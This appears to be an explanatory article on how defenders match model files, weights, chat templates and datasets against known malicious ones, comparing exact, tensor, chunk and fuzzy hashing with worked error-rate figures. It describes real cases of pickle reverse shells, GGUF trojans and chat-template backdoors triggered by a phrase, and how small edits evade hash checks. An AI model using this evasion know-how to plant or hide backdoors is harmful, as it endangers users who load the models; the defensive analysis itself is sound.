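# Similarity measures for matching AI models, code and datasets against known malicious ones

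## What is compared, and with what

In computer security, similarity matching means comparing a new file with records of files known to be harmful and measuring how similar they are. Antivirus companies have long done this with ordinary software, and defenders can do the same with the files used to build AI systems: model files, weights, adapters, code, agent skills and datasets. Any such file or set of files is an *artifact*. An *indicator* is a recorded, checkable feature of something known to be malicious, and a *threat knowledge base* is a collection of indicators kept with their context. Matching is difficult because a malicious artifact can change a good deal and stay malicious, and many harmless artifacts closely resemble it.

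On January 20, 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither model, and the site removed both within 24 hours. Both were in the format of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. A PyTorch file is normally a compressed archive containing a *pickle*, a file in Python's own format for saving objects, and loading a pickle can run code. The *payload*, the part of an artifact that does the harm, was at the start of the pickle. It was a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to an attacker's server and takes commands from there.

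ReversingLabs published seven indicators for recognizing the models: the names of the two repositories (glockr1/ballr7, and who-r-u0000 followed by a long row of zeros), the server's IP address, and four SHA-1 hashes. SHA-1 is an *exact hash*, a short cryptographic digest that in practice matches only identical input. Each repository has two hashes, one for the PyTorch container and one for the pickle inside it, according to the labels in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the list.

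Now suppose the attacker uploads a slightly changed copy. Each row here keeps the changes of the rows above it:

| Change to the copy | Repository name | Container hash | Pickle hash | IP address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, same files | no match | match | match | match |
| Same pickle in a new container | no match | no match | match | match |
| Any change to the pickle | no match | no match | no match | match |
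| New server | no match | no match | no match | no match |

The pickle hash helps only a tool that can open the container. These two containers used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, and ReversingLabs thinks that is probably why the scanner missed them. The IP address helps only a tool that can extract it from the payload or monitor the connection.

The IP address lasts longest, but it is also the weakest evidence. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) describe this as a general trade-off in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. A good cryptographic hash produces practically no false alarms, but even a trivial edit defeats it. An IP address is harder for the attacker to change, but a cloud provider may reassign it to somebody innocent, or it may belong to a legitimate server that the attacker broke into.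 They therefore insist that an indicator come with context, including the role it played and when it was last seen in use.

Attackers do upload near-copies of malicious files. *From .pth to p0wned*, an analysis by the security company Rapid7, covers several malicious PyTorch files from one Hugging Face account. Two of them, ws.pth and kcp.pth, are 495 bytes long and run commands that download a script from the same IP address. The commands differ by one letter in the name of the remote file. The two files' hashes are completely different, so a defender who had only the hash of ws.pth would have let kcp.pth through.

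### What a repository holds

A "model" on Hugging Face is a repository that may hold many files in several formats, and each file's format determines what can be compared.

Pickle-based files are the oldest concern. The format can represent almost any Python object and, for the same reason, can call almost any Python function. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Hugging Face had released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file encodes only weight values, the numbers a model has learned, arranged in arrays called tensors. But developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, where someone may still load it.

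GGUF, which dates from August 2023, is a single-file format for running language models, which are usually *quantised* first, meaning their weights are stored at lower precision to save space. The file contains a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. The metadata includes the *chat template*, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. This ratio is encouraging for matching, because a defender who could never inspect every file could plausibly read every template.

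Configuration files accompany the weights. They describe the model's architecture and can point the loader to Python code in the same repository. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a *base model* (the pretrained model from which others are derived) and are useless without it. Datasets have their own repositories, which sometimes include loading scripts. An *agent skill* is a package of metadata, written instructions and code that gives an AI agent a new ability.

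A model file's extension does not always identify its format. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a detection tool that supports 36 model formats. The paper notes that a file ending in .bin may be a zipped pickle, a bare pickle or a different kind of PyTorch archive, so the tool has to inspect the file's first bytes to identify the format.

### Where the harm sits

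The ReversingLabs models did harm through code that runs when the model is loaded, but such code doesn't have to be in a pickle file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (November 2026) reported on research by the security company JFrog into a fake model whose configuration file pointed to malicious Python files. Two pickle files in the repository contained the same payload. Five hours later, the same account published another malicious model with no weights, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to scan.

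The instructions and templates bundled with a model can also be compared. Fogel and colleagues replaced the chat templates of eighteen models with versions that insert hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, and they measured no degradation when it did not. Because the attack leaves the weights unchanged, comparing them with the legitimate model's weights would show a perfect match and miss the attack. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds.

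Harm in the trained weights is harder to see because weights are numbers, not readable text. A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and its only trace in the file is slightly different numbers. Finally, harm can come from data. A poisoned dataset usually does nothing on disk but harms the models trained on it, while other datasets are harmful because of what they contain.

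Real attacks do not always keep to one place. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found two GGUF files with a Windows trojan placed after the last tensor, in a region that model loaders never read. On its own the trojan would have stayed there. The attacker later altered the chat templates so that the model would give users a command that started it. A record of this attack that covered only the template, or only the trojan, would describe half of it. (Safetensors does not permit the same trick, because its loader refuses a file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly.)

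### How much there is to compare with

Krawczyk and colleagues, at the Polish research arm of the telecoms company Orange, make the most direct attempt to explain how this matching should work. In their review, they ask what a threat knowledge base for AI should contain and how a defender should measure the similarity between its indicators and a new artifact. They propose combining exact lookups, by hash or repository name, with two looser kinds of search. The first uses *fuzzy hashes*, short digests that are similar when the underlying byte sequences are similar, such as TLSH and LZJD from malware analysis. The second uses learned hashes, where a neural network turns features such as weights, architecture or dataset profiles into a short binary code. A defender could then add up the scores from several methods.

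The list is sensible, but Krawczyk and colleagues run none of these methods on an AI artifact. For fuzzy hashing they cite work on malicious Windows programs, and for one of the learned hashes they cite a paper from an image-processing conference. They write that such techniques can detect previously unseen malicious models "if they are similar to known threats". That is nearly true by definition, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a given measure scores a given variant as similar. They leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future work.

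They also find that few malicious models have been documented, and they describe the coverage of existing reports as "very limited". Their examples are the four ReversingLabs hashes and a report on nine models from a single user.

Later scans have added few cases. Ali and Case examined 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, two of which they single out as real-world malware. An earlier study that they cite found 91 among more than 705,000. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and reported five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. By contrast, Paine and colleagues counted about 5.4 million SHA-256 hashes in AlienVault, a single open exchange for conventional threat indicators, as of January 2023. Researchers who test measures on malicious models therefore tend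 to make some of their own. For example, the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues assembled include both real and synthetic ones.

### Four things that "similar" can mean

The claim that a file is similar to a known malicious one can mean at least four things, and a measure that is good for one of them may be useless for another.

A match can mean that the two are the *same file*. This is the narrowest relation, but it is still worth checking. By November 29, 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün reported. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a model with 173 downloads on Ollama, another service that distributes models. Its file had the same SHA-256 hash as a file from one of the five repositories. Cornelißen did not have to download the model to check this, because Ollama's manifest lists the hash.

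A match can mean that two different files carry the *same payload*. Of Düzgün's two trojan-bearing models, for example, one carried the program unchanged and the other carried it compressed. Compression removes the byte patterns that a scanner would look for, so the two payloads look unrelated until someone unpacks the second.

Two models may also share a *lineage*, meaning that their weights descend from a common source. Companies typically release a model at full precision, and volunteers then produce the quantised files that most people run. These files have different bytes from the original and from each other, but they are essentially the same model. Lineage is useful for tracing where a backdoored model has spread. Shared lineage is not evidence of harm by itself, because a malicious model built on a popular base model is related to thousands of harmless ones.

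Finally, two artifacts may show the *same behaviour* with nothing else in common. An attacker can swap one Python function for another that does the same job, or train the same backdoor into two unrelated models. Ali and Case's tool loads and runs each model under observation and compares its requests to the operating system with 195 attack patterns. It detected all 29 published variants they tried, while no scanner that only reads the file did. However, the tool has to run each artifact, which takes a median of 12.3 seconds, and it misses any payload that stays dormant during the test.

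A malicious file can closely resemble a harmless one, as a remote-login server with a backdoor resembles the ordinary version. Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues (2014) give this example in *Approximate Matching*, a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST. They recommend approximate matching for finding things that resemble known bad files, and warn against using it to clear files because they resemble known good ones.

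### Four ways to put a number on it

Breitinger and colleagues define similarity through *features*, the basic elements that a method extracts from each artifact and checks for equality. The result depends heavily on which features are chosen. In their example, the strings "ababa" and "cdcdc" are similar if the feature is the pattern of alternating between two characters, but not if the features are the characters themselves. Four simple measures underlie most of the methods used in practice.

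*Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Rapid7's two malicious files fetch scripts called "slk" and "slw", and the Hamming distance between those names is 1. The SHA-256 hashes of the two files differ in 58 of their 64 hexadecimal digits. Two random hashes would differ in 60 on average, so the distance between exact hashes doesn't show how much the files differ. Fuzzy and learned hashes are designed to give similar files similar hashes.

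*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. "abcdef" and "xabcde" differ at every position, so their Hamming distance is 6, but their edit distance is only 2, because inserting the x and deleting the f turns the first into the second. Edit distance is therefore much better for comparing material that has moved. It is also slow to compute, because the standard method fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions. For two 5-gigabyte model files, the table would have 25 quintillion cells.

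*Jaccard similarity* compares sets. It is the number of elements that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one repository holds a configuration file, a tokenizer, weights and a template, and another holds the same first three and a script, they share three of five distinct elements, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. The order and position of the elements don't affect the score.

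Jaccard similarity can miss a malicious payload in an AI artifact because the artifact is often enormous and the payload tiny. Suppose a payload has 20 features, all of which appear in a model file with 2,000. The Jaccard similarity is 20/2,000, or 0.01, so the file looks unrelated to the payload. Dividing the number of shared features by the number in the payload instead gives 20/20, or 1. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish *resemblance*, which is how alike two things are as wholes, from *containment*, which is whether one thing is inside the other. Searching for a known payload in a large model file is a test of containment, and a resemblance score will usually give the wrong answer.

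*Cosine similarity* compares two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space, by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. For (1, 2) and (2, 4) it gives exactly 1, because the arrows point the same way and length does not count. This suits model weights, where scale may not matter, but a high score can mislead. The lists (10, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so if the difference in the last entry is the backdoor, the score barely reflects it.

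### Error rates

All four measures produce a number, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the cut-off for what counts as a match. An altered copy of a malicious artifact that falls on the non-matching side is a *missed variant*, and a harmless artifact that falls on the matching side is a *false match*. A false match can occur even when the measure is accurate. For example, a lineage test may correctly find that two models share an ancestor, but the match is still false if the new model is harmless.

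The *true positive rate* is the share of malicious artifacts that the method reports. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless artifacts that it reports. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct.

The results for PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, show how much true positive rate, false positive rate and precision can differ. PickleBall is a loader that refuses suspicious pickle files, not a similarity measure, but the three figures are calculated the same way. In a test on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, it refused all the malicious ones, a true positive rate of 100%. It also failed to load about 51 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. So 84 of about 135 refusals were correct, a precision of 62%. The precision depends on the share of malicious models, which was one in four in this test set. Ali and Case found about one in 3,500,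 and at that rate the same loader would have a precision of roughly 0.1%.

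## Exact hashes of files, tensors and chunks

An exact hash almost never produces a false match, so it avoids the low precision of a loader like PickleBall. SHA-256, the usual choice today, turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits. The algorithm pads the input, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes them one after another into a running value, which is the hash once the last block has been mixed in. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same one.

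Accidental matches are not a realistic worry either. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes. If a defender compared 5.7 million model files with the 5.4 million hashes that Paine and colleagues counted in AlienVault, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 3 in 10⁶⁴. So when a SHA-256 hash flags a harmless file, the mistake is almost certainly in the knowledge base: somebody recorded the hash of something harmless. (SHA-1, which ReversingLabs used, is weaker. In 2017 researchers built two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to construct both files for the purpose.)

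The mixing is also why changing one bit prevents a match. The change alters the running value, and every later step starts from that altered value, so about half of the 256 bits of the final hash differ.

### Changes that break a file hash

Ideally, a match would survive any change that leaves the payload alone. A hash of the whole file fails this test after quite ordinary operations:

- Re-saving a model can change the order of its tensors. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, note that many safetensors files hold their tensors in alphabetical order, not in the order of the base model's file.
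- Recompressing an archive changes most of its bytes, even if the pickle inside stays the same.
- Renaming a tensor changes the file's header, which holds the names.
- Editing metadata changes the header too. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives the example of a GGUF file of more than 8 GB. After an edit to one line of metadata, a storage system that works with whole files has to save the entire file again.

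Whole-file hashes are still in daily use. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many malware scanners, announced that its results would appear next to files on Hugging Face. Hugging Face says it looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database and retrieves a status, clean or malicious, if VirusTotal has analysed that hash before. The lookup returns no status for a near-copy of a malicious file until VirusTotal has analysed the copy itself, so a missing status does not mean that a file is clean.

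### Hashing smaller pieces

The obvious remedy is to hash parts of the file separately, so that changing one part leaves the other hashes intact. In a model file, the natural part to hash is the tensor. The header of a safetensors or GGUF file lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position. A tool uses the header to find each tensor, hashes only the bytes that encode its values, and compares the resulting set of hashes with the set from a known malicious model.

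Suppose someone reorders the three tensors in a file, renames two of them and rewrites the model's description. The hash of the whole file changes completely, but the hash of each tensor stays the same, so the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets of tensor hashes is 1.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, includes *llama-gguf-hash*, which computes one hash for each tensor and another for all the tensor data together. According to its documentation, this lets users check that the weights are intact even if someone has updated the metadata. The gguf-checksum script in Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* sorts the file's fields before hashing them, so their order doesn't affect the result.

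A tensor hash is still an exact hash, so any change to the tensor's values changes it, including storing them at a different precision. The embedding tensor has a row for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so adding a few words also changes its hash, even though nearly all its rows may stay the same.

Tensor hashes also miss poisoned chat templates and trojans placed after the last tensor, like those Düzgün found. A defender therefore needs separate hashes of the template, the other metadata and any leftover bytes.

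A language model is a stack of *layers*, each with several tensors, and a tool can compute one hash per layer instead of one per tensor. This produces fewer hashes, but one changed tensor breaks the match for its whole layer.

*Content-defined chunking* cuts a file into small pieces without any knowledge of its format, using the content itself to decide where to cut. If a tool cut every 64 KB instead, inserting two bytes near the start of the file would shift everything after them, and almost every later chunk would have a different hash. Comparing two editions of a book page by page has the same problem if the author has added a sentence to chapter one. Comparing them sentence by sentence works much better, because a full stop ends a sentence wherever it falls on the page.

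Model files have no punctuation to mark where chunks should end, so the tool uses a *rolling hash*, a number computed from the most recent few dozen bytes. It takes little computation to update as the tool moves forward one byte at a time. Whenever the number fits a chosen pattern, the tool makes a cut. The same run of bytes produces the same cut wherever it is in the file, so an insertion changes the chunk it falls in and perhaps a neighbour or two, after which the cuts fall between the same bytes as before. The tool then identifies each chunk by a cryptographic hash of its contents. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* sets a target chunk size of 64 KB, with a minimum of 8 KB and a maximum of 128 KB.

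Chunks cover the whole file, including the template and anything after the last tensor. They work well for large payloads, because a trojan of several megabytes would fill many chunks of its own, and most of these would have the same hashes if the attacker put the trojan into another model. But a payload of a few hundred bytes usually shares a chunk with the surrounding data, so the chunk's hash changes when that data does.

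### How common exact duplicates are

The best evidence on how often exact matches occur comes from research on saving disk space. Using data from March 2025, Wang and colleagues found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face, or about one in five, were exact duplicates. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate. Some were existing models that users had re-uploaded unchanged. Others were common base models, tokenizers or configuration files that many repositories share.

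They then took a sample of 1,742 repositories, with 20 terabytes of data, and measured how much of it they could remove as duplicate at each level:

| Unit hashed | Average size | Distinct hashes | Data removed | Speed (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3,717 MB | 5,683 | 3.8% | 6,503 |
| Layer | 306 MB | 63,878 | 7.5% | 1,290 |
| Tensor | 41.6 MB | 452,109 | 11.1% | 1,350 |
| Chunk | 0.085 MB | 221,818,920 | 12.1% | 52 |

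Based on these figures, tensors look like the best unit to hash. Hashing tensors finds over 90% of what hashing chunks finds, with about one five-hundredth as many hashes, and takes 12 seconds instead of five minutes for a 16 GB model.

The choice between tensor and chunk hashing is less clear in the final version of the paper, *ZipLLM* by Wang, Lan and colleagues, which used a new sample of 3,048 models and left out repositories that contain only adapters. File hashes removed 3.2% of the data, layer hashes 5.4%, tensor hashes 8.3% and chunk hashes 14.8%, so tensor hashing removed only 56% as much as chunk hashing. Chunking also became much faster, reaching 2,560 MB/s with new code and a larger machine, although tensor hashing was still about 15 times faster. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, an older study of 900 models by Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024),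 found that duplicate layers took up 5.72% of layer storage, which is close to both of the later layer figures.

All these percentages measure storage redundancy, not detection. No one in these studies was looking for malicious files, so 3.8% does not mean that a file hash would catch 3.8% of malicious variants.

The study shows that people often re-upload model files unchanged. When a malicious file spreads this way, its hash matches every copy, no matter who uploaded it. Paine and colleagues make the same point about conventional malware: if several attackers use the same program, one hash blocks it for all of them. The trojan-bearing model that Cornelißen found on Ollama is an AI example. It is unknown how often attackers, as opposed to ordinary users, re-upload files unchanged, and they have an obvious reason to alter them, since any change to a file changes its hash.

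Nearly all the models on Hugging Face are *fine-tuned*, meaning that they are base models that someone has trained further. The 1,742 sampled models came from only five families, yet removing every duplicate tensor reduced the data by only 11%. Fine-tuning evidently changes most tensors, if only slightly. So if someone fine-tunes a backdoored model, the result may well share no exact tensor hashes with the original. A defender would then have to measure how close the weights are, as Wang and colleagues do with a metric called bit distance.

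A tensor hash from one quantised copy of a malicious model could identify another copy, although a hash of the whole file could not. Wang and colleagues tested a 191 GB repository of GGUF versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Removing duplicate tensors cut it to 93 GB, and so did removing duplicate chunks, probably because different versions store some of their tensors at the same precision.

In *ZipLLM*, Wang and colleagues found that compressing models before looking for duplicate chunks hid duplicates. A matching tool should therefore unpack an archive before hashing its contents.

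### One changed tensor out of 291

Suppose a knowledge base contains a malicious model stored as a single 16 GB file. The model has 291 tensors, with nine in each of its 32 layers and three outside the layers. A defender then finds another model that is identical except for one 34 MB tensor in one of the layers.

| Unit hashed | Hashes that still match |
|---|---|
| File | 0 of 1 |
| Layer | 31 of 32 |
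| Tensor | 290 of 291 |
| Chunk | all but about 500 of 244,000 |

Comparing file hashes does not reveal that the two models are related. Comparing layer hashes does, but it doesn't reveal that eight tensors in the affected layer are unchanged. Tensor hashes identify exactly which tensor differs, and chunk hashes can locate the change more precisely. If only one number in the tensor had changed, the tensor row would be the same, but all except one or two chunks would match.

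A new model that has 290 of 291 tensors in common with a known malicious model may still be harmless. If the harm is a backdoor spread over most of the tensors, the new model very probably has it too. But if the attacker made the malicious model by changing only one tensor of a popular base model, the new model could be the original base model, which is harmless and differs only in that tensor.

### Shared components

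The same problem arises with any component that a malicious artifact shares with harmless ones. For example, a malicious repository may contain one bad script next to a tokenizer (the file that defines how a model splits text into pieces), a configuration file and weights, all copied from a well-known model. A tool that records the hash of every file in that repository as an indicator will flag every harmless repository with the same tokenizer.

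The hash of a file in a malicious model can also match thousands of benign models that share the file. In the *ZipLLM* sample of 3,048 models, 1,431 were derived from Llama 3.1, a base model from Meta. If all of them kept the original tokenizer and only one was malicious, an indicator based on the tokenizer's hash would flag all 1,431, a precision of 0.07%.

An indicator must therefore cover only what is unique to the malicious artifact. In principle, the defender only has to list the hashes of all the artifact's components and delete each one that also occurs in a harmless artifact. For the base model with one altered tensor, this deletes 290 hashes and leaves one. It also deletes the hashes of components that are identical by coincidence, such as a tensor of 4,096 zeros, which has the same hash even in unrelated models if they store it at the same precision.

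To do this, the defender needs a large collection of hashes from harmless artifacts. Subtracting the hashes of the base model that the uploader names isn't enough, because most uploaders don't name one. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% had usable information about their base model. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half lacked it. Some of the existing information is wrong because users copy it from other repositories.

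So the defender has to compare against the whole hub, which is easier with tensor hashes because there are far fewer of them than chunk hashes. Wang and colleagues estimate that in 2024, when Hugging Face held 17 PB of models, an index of every tensor would have taken about 22 GB and an index of every chunk 12.5 TB. The tensor index fits in the memory of a single server. The list of malicious hashes is much smaller than either index.

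A rule that discards any hash found in many repositories would also discard the hashes of malicious files that users have re-uploaded widely. Rarity does not show that a component is harmful either, because any newly fine-tuned model has tensors that occur nowhere else, whether or not it has a backdoor.

An analyst therefore still has to work out which part causes the harm. They can do this for a script or a chat template by reading it. With a backdoor, they may know only that 200 of the 291 tensors differ from the base model, not which of them produce the bad behaviour. The safest indicator is then the whole set of 200 hashes. It will identify unchanged copies and copies with only some of those tensors altered, but not a copy whose owner has fine-tuned all of them.

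## Fuzzy hashes of raw bytes

A defender who has only the fuzzy hash of a malicious file can still measure how similar a new file is to it. The hashing tool reads raw bytes, so it can hash a pickle, a script or a table of weights without identifying the format.

*Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), a paper on checking files against private blocklists, lists ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH as the most common fuzzy hashes and notes that VirusTotal and VirusShare, an archive of malware samples, use them. LZJD is less common, but Krawczyk and colleagues name it alongside TLSH as a candidate for AI artifacts. The four algorithms measure different things, so two versions of the same program can be almost identical according to TLSH and have nothing in common according to ssdeep.

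### ssdeep

ssdeep dates from 2006, when Kornblum, in *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing* (2006), adapted a spam detector called spamsum for use in digital forensics. It begins like content-defined chunking, with a rolling hash that decides where to cut the file. But Hugging Face's chunks are about 64 KB in any file, whereas ssdeep aims for roughly 64 pieces in any file, so a larger file gets larger pieces. The typical length of a piece, the *block size* b, depends on the file's length n in bytes:

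b = 3 × 2^⌊log₂(n / 192)⌋

The smallest block size is 3 bytes, 192 is 64 times 3, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The tool cuts wherever the rolling hash leaves a remainder of b − 1 when divided by b. In random-looking data this happens about once every b bytes.

The tool then hashes each piece and keeps six bits of the result, enough to pick one of 64 characters. These characters, in order, form the fuzzy hash. If there are fewer than 32 of them, the tool halves the block size b and starts again. It also computes a second string with a block size of 2b.

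To compare two files, ssdeep computes an edit distance e between their strings. Inserting or deleting a character costs 1, changing one costs 3 and swapping two neighbours costs 5. If the strings have lengths l₁ and l₂, the score is

M = 100 − 100e / (l₁ + l₂)

so 100 means that the strings are identical. Suppose that two strings of 64 characters differ in one place. The cheapest repair is to delete the old character and insert the new one, at a cost of 2, and the score is 98. (Kornblum counts this as a cost of 1, which gives 99.)

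Two further rules can rule out a match. ssdeep can compare two files only if their block sizes are equal or one is double the other, so the files must be roughly similar in size. And as Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti explain in *Beyond Precision and Recall* (2018), the score is 0 unless their hashes share a run of at least seven characters. This prevents accidental matches, but a few scattered changes can then lower the score more than one large change.

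### sdhash

sdhash, which Vassil Roussev introduced in 2010, looks for the unusual parts of a file. In each neighbourhood it picks the sequence of 64 bytes that is least likely to turn up by chance. It can't store the frequency of every possible sequence, so it estimates rarity from how varied the bytes are, using statistics from a sample of real files. It ignores sequences that carry little information, such as long runs of zeros.

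The tool hashes each chosen sequence and records it in a *Bloom filter*, a row of bits that all start at 0. The hash determines which few bits switch to 1. If two filters have more 1s in common than chance would explain, they probably contain some of the same sequences. Each filter takes up 256 bytes and covers 7 to 8 KB of the file on average (Roussev, 2011, *An Evaluation of Forensic Similarity Hashes*). A larger file needs more filters, so the digest grows with the file and is about 2–3% of its size.

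To compare two digests, sdhash takes each filter in the shorter one, finds its best match in the longer one, and averages the results into a score from 0 to 100. The score is closer to a level of confidence that the files have something substantial in common, and Roussev warns against reading it as a percentage of overlap.

Because sdhash averages over the shorter digest, its score is nearly a test of containment, which suits searching for a payload. Roussev hid blocks of random data inside larger random files and measured how large the outer file could be with the tools still finding the block at least 95% of the time. For a 64 KB block, ssdeep met that threshold in files up to 192 KB, and sdhash met it in files up to 64 MB, the largest he tried for that block.

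### TLSH

TLSH, published in 2013 by researchers at the security company Trend Micro, counts short byte patterns regardless of where they occur in the file. It slides a window of five bytes along the file. At each step it forms the six combinations of three bytes that include the window's last byte, so the window ABCDE gives ABE, ACE, ADE, BCE, BDE and CDE. It hashes each triplet to one of 128 buckets and adds one to that bucket's count.

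At the end, TLSH sorts the buckets into quarters by their counts and records each bucket's quarter in two bits. The digest also holds a checksum and the file's approximate length. To compare two digests, TLSH adds up their differences. The result is a distance with no upper limit, where 0 means the files are the same or nearly the same. Tan (2021), in *BCD*, reports that TLSH's creators found many more false matches beyond a distance of 100. The input must be at least 50 bytes long.

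Pagani and colleagues compare the three tools by analogy with text documents. ssdeep links two documents only if they share something like a chapter, and sdhash only if they share a phrase. TLSH can link documents just because they use similar words, for example because they are in the same language.

### LZJD and MinHash

*Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* (Raff and Nicholas, 2017) describes LZJD, which compares files using an idea from file compression. LZJD reads each file from the beginning and builds a set of substrings. It repeatedly takes the shortest string that isn't in the set yet, adds it, and continues from the byte after it. The word "banana" gives b, a, n and an. The last a adds nothing because it is already in the set and no bytes follow it. "bananas" gives b, a, n, an and as. The two sets share four of five distinct substrings, so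 their Jaccard similarity is 0.8.

A real file yields far too many substrings to keep, so LZJD estimates the Jaccard similarity J with a technique called *MinHash*. It hashes every substring to a number and keeps only the k smallest numbers. Hash values are effectively random, so the k smallest values across both files are a random sample of all the substrings in either. The share of that sample that occurs in both files is an estimate of J, just as a poll estimates the share of voters who support a candidate. It also has the same standard error as a poll:

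√(J(1 − J) / k)

LZJD uses k = 1,024, which gives a standard error of 0.016 when J is 0.5 and 0.003 when J is 0.01. Raff and Nicholas quote the cruder figure of 1/√k, or about 3%. The standard error doesn't depend on the size of the file, so in principle a 4 KB digest is enough for a file of any length. With k = 64, an estimate of 0.28 would have a standard error of 0.056, which is too rough for many purposes.

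### Tests on ordinary software

All the comparative tests used conventional programs and documents. Those from before 2025 are useful mainly as history, because they explain why security companies trust or distrust a given tool but don't show how well it works on AI models.

Raff and Nicholas took malware samples whose *family* was known, a family being a group of programs that derive from the same source code. For each sample, they looked up the most similar sample in the rest of the collection and checked whether it came from the same family. They used 10,868 Windows samples from 9 families and 4,664 Android samples from 20. The table gives the share of correct answers, with each family counting equally:

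| Test set | ssdeep | sdhash | LZJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, raw bytes | 38.4% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| Windows, disassembled into readable code | 26.6% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| Android, compressed package | 13.6% | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| Android, unpacked | 24.2% | 8.3% | 87.5% |

On the Android samples, sdhash did barely better than the 5% expected from guessing. It matched samples on features that nearly all Android apps share, so the average score of a sample's nearest neighbour was 99.7 out of 100. No threshold would have removed these false matches.

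LZJD's results are impressive, but they come from its inventors' own test, which measures ranking. Every sample had relatives in the collection, and the tool only had to rank one of them first. In another experiment, the inventors took a random 1% fragment of a document and searched for its source among about 4,500 complete files. LZJD ranked the right file first 98.5% of the time, sdhash 57.9% and ssdeep never, but LZJD's average score for a correct answer was 1.3 out of 100. A defender needs a score threshold, because most files they check have no malicious relative, and the top-ranked match for those files is irrelevant. A threshold as low as 1.3 would not work, because LZJD gives even unrelated random files a score above zero.

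Tan's study does report error rates at fixed thresholds. It used functions from Mirai, a family of malware that infects routers and cameras, in versions for nine types of processor. Of 893,116 pairs of functions, 3,473 had the same name, and Tan counted these as true matches. The study also included SimHash, which condenses a file's features into 64 bits so that similar inputs differ in few of them. Here is each algorithm at the loosest threshold that kept its false positive rate to 5% or less:

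| Algorithm | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | score of 55 | 68.1% | 2.8% |
| ssdeep | score of 5 | 62.5% | 5.0% |
| SimHash | distance of 13 | 51.6% | 4.9% |
| TLSH | distance of 80 | 47.9% | 4.7% |

Tan ranks TLSH second and ssdeep last by performance over all thresholds, but ssdeep is well ahead of TLSH at a false positive rate that a defender might tolerate. Even MinHash has a precision of only 9% at a false positive rate of 2.8%, with about 25,000 false matches against 2,400 correct ones, because true matches were so rare. Some of the false matches may be similar functions with different names. Tan translated each function into a simplified, standard form before hashing it, so none of these figures apply to raw files.

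Pagani and colleagues examined why the tools fail. They inserted instructions that do nothing into a program of over 150,000 instructions, and in some runs two insertions reduced the similarity score to zero. The extra bytes had moved a block of data, which changed every reference to that data and scattered small differences over eight sections of the file. TLSH was the exception, and its distance stayed small even after 10,000 insertions because scattered changes hardly affect the overall counts.

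They then made four realistic changes to each of two malware programs, such as giving the program a new server address or adding a function. ssdeep scored 0 in all eight cases, while TLSH, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, scored between 84 and 99. TLSH handles scattered edits best, but it is nearly useless for finding a small file inside a large one. When they tried to recognise 647 small library files inside the much larger programs that contained them, TLSH found 0.4%, sdhash 12.8% and ssdeep none.

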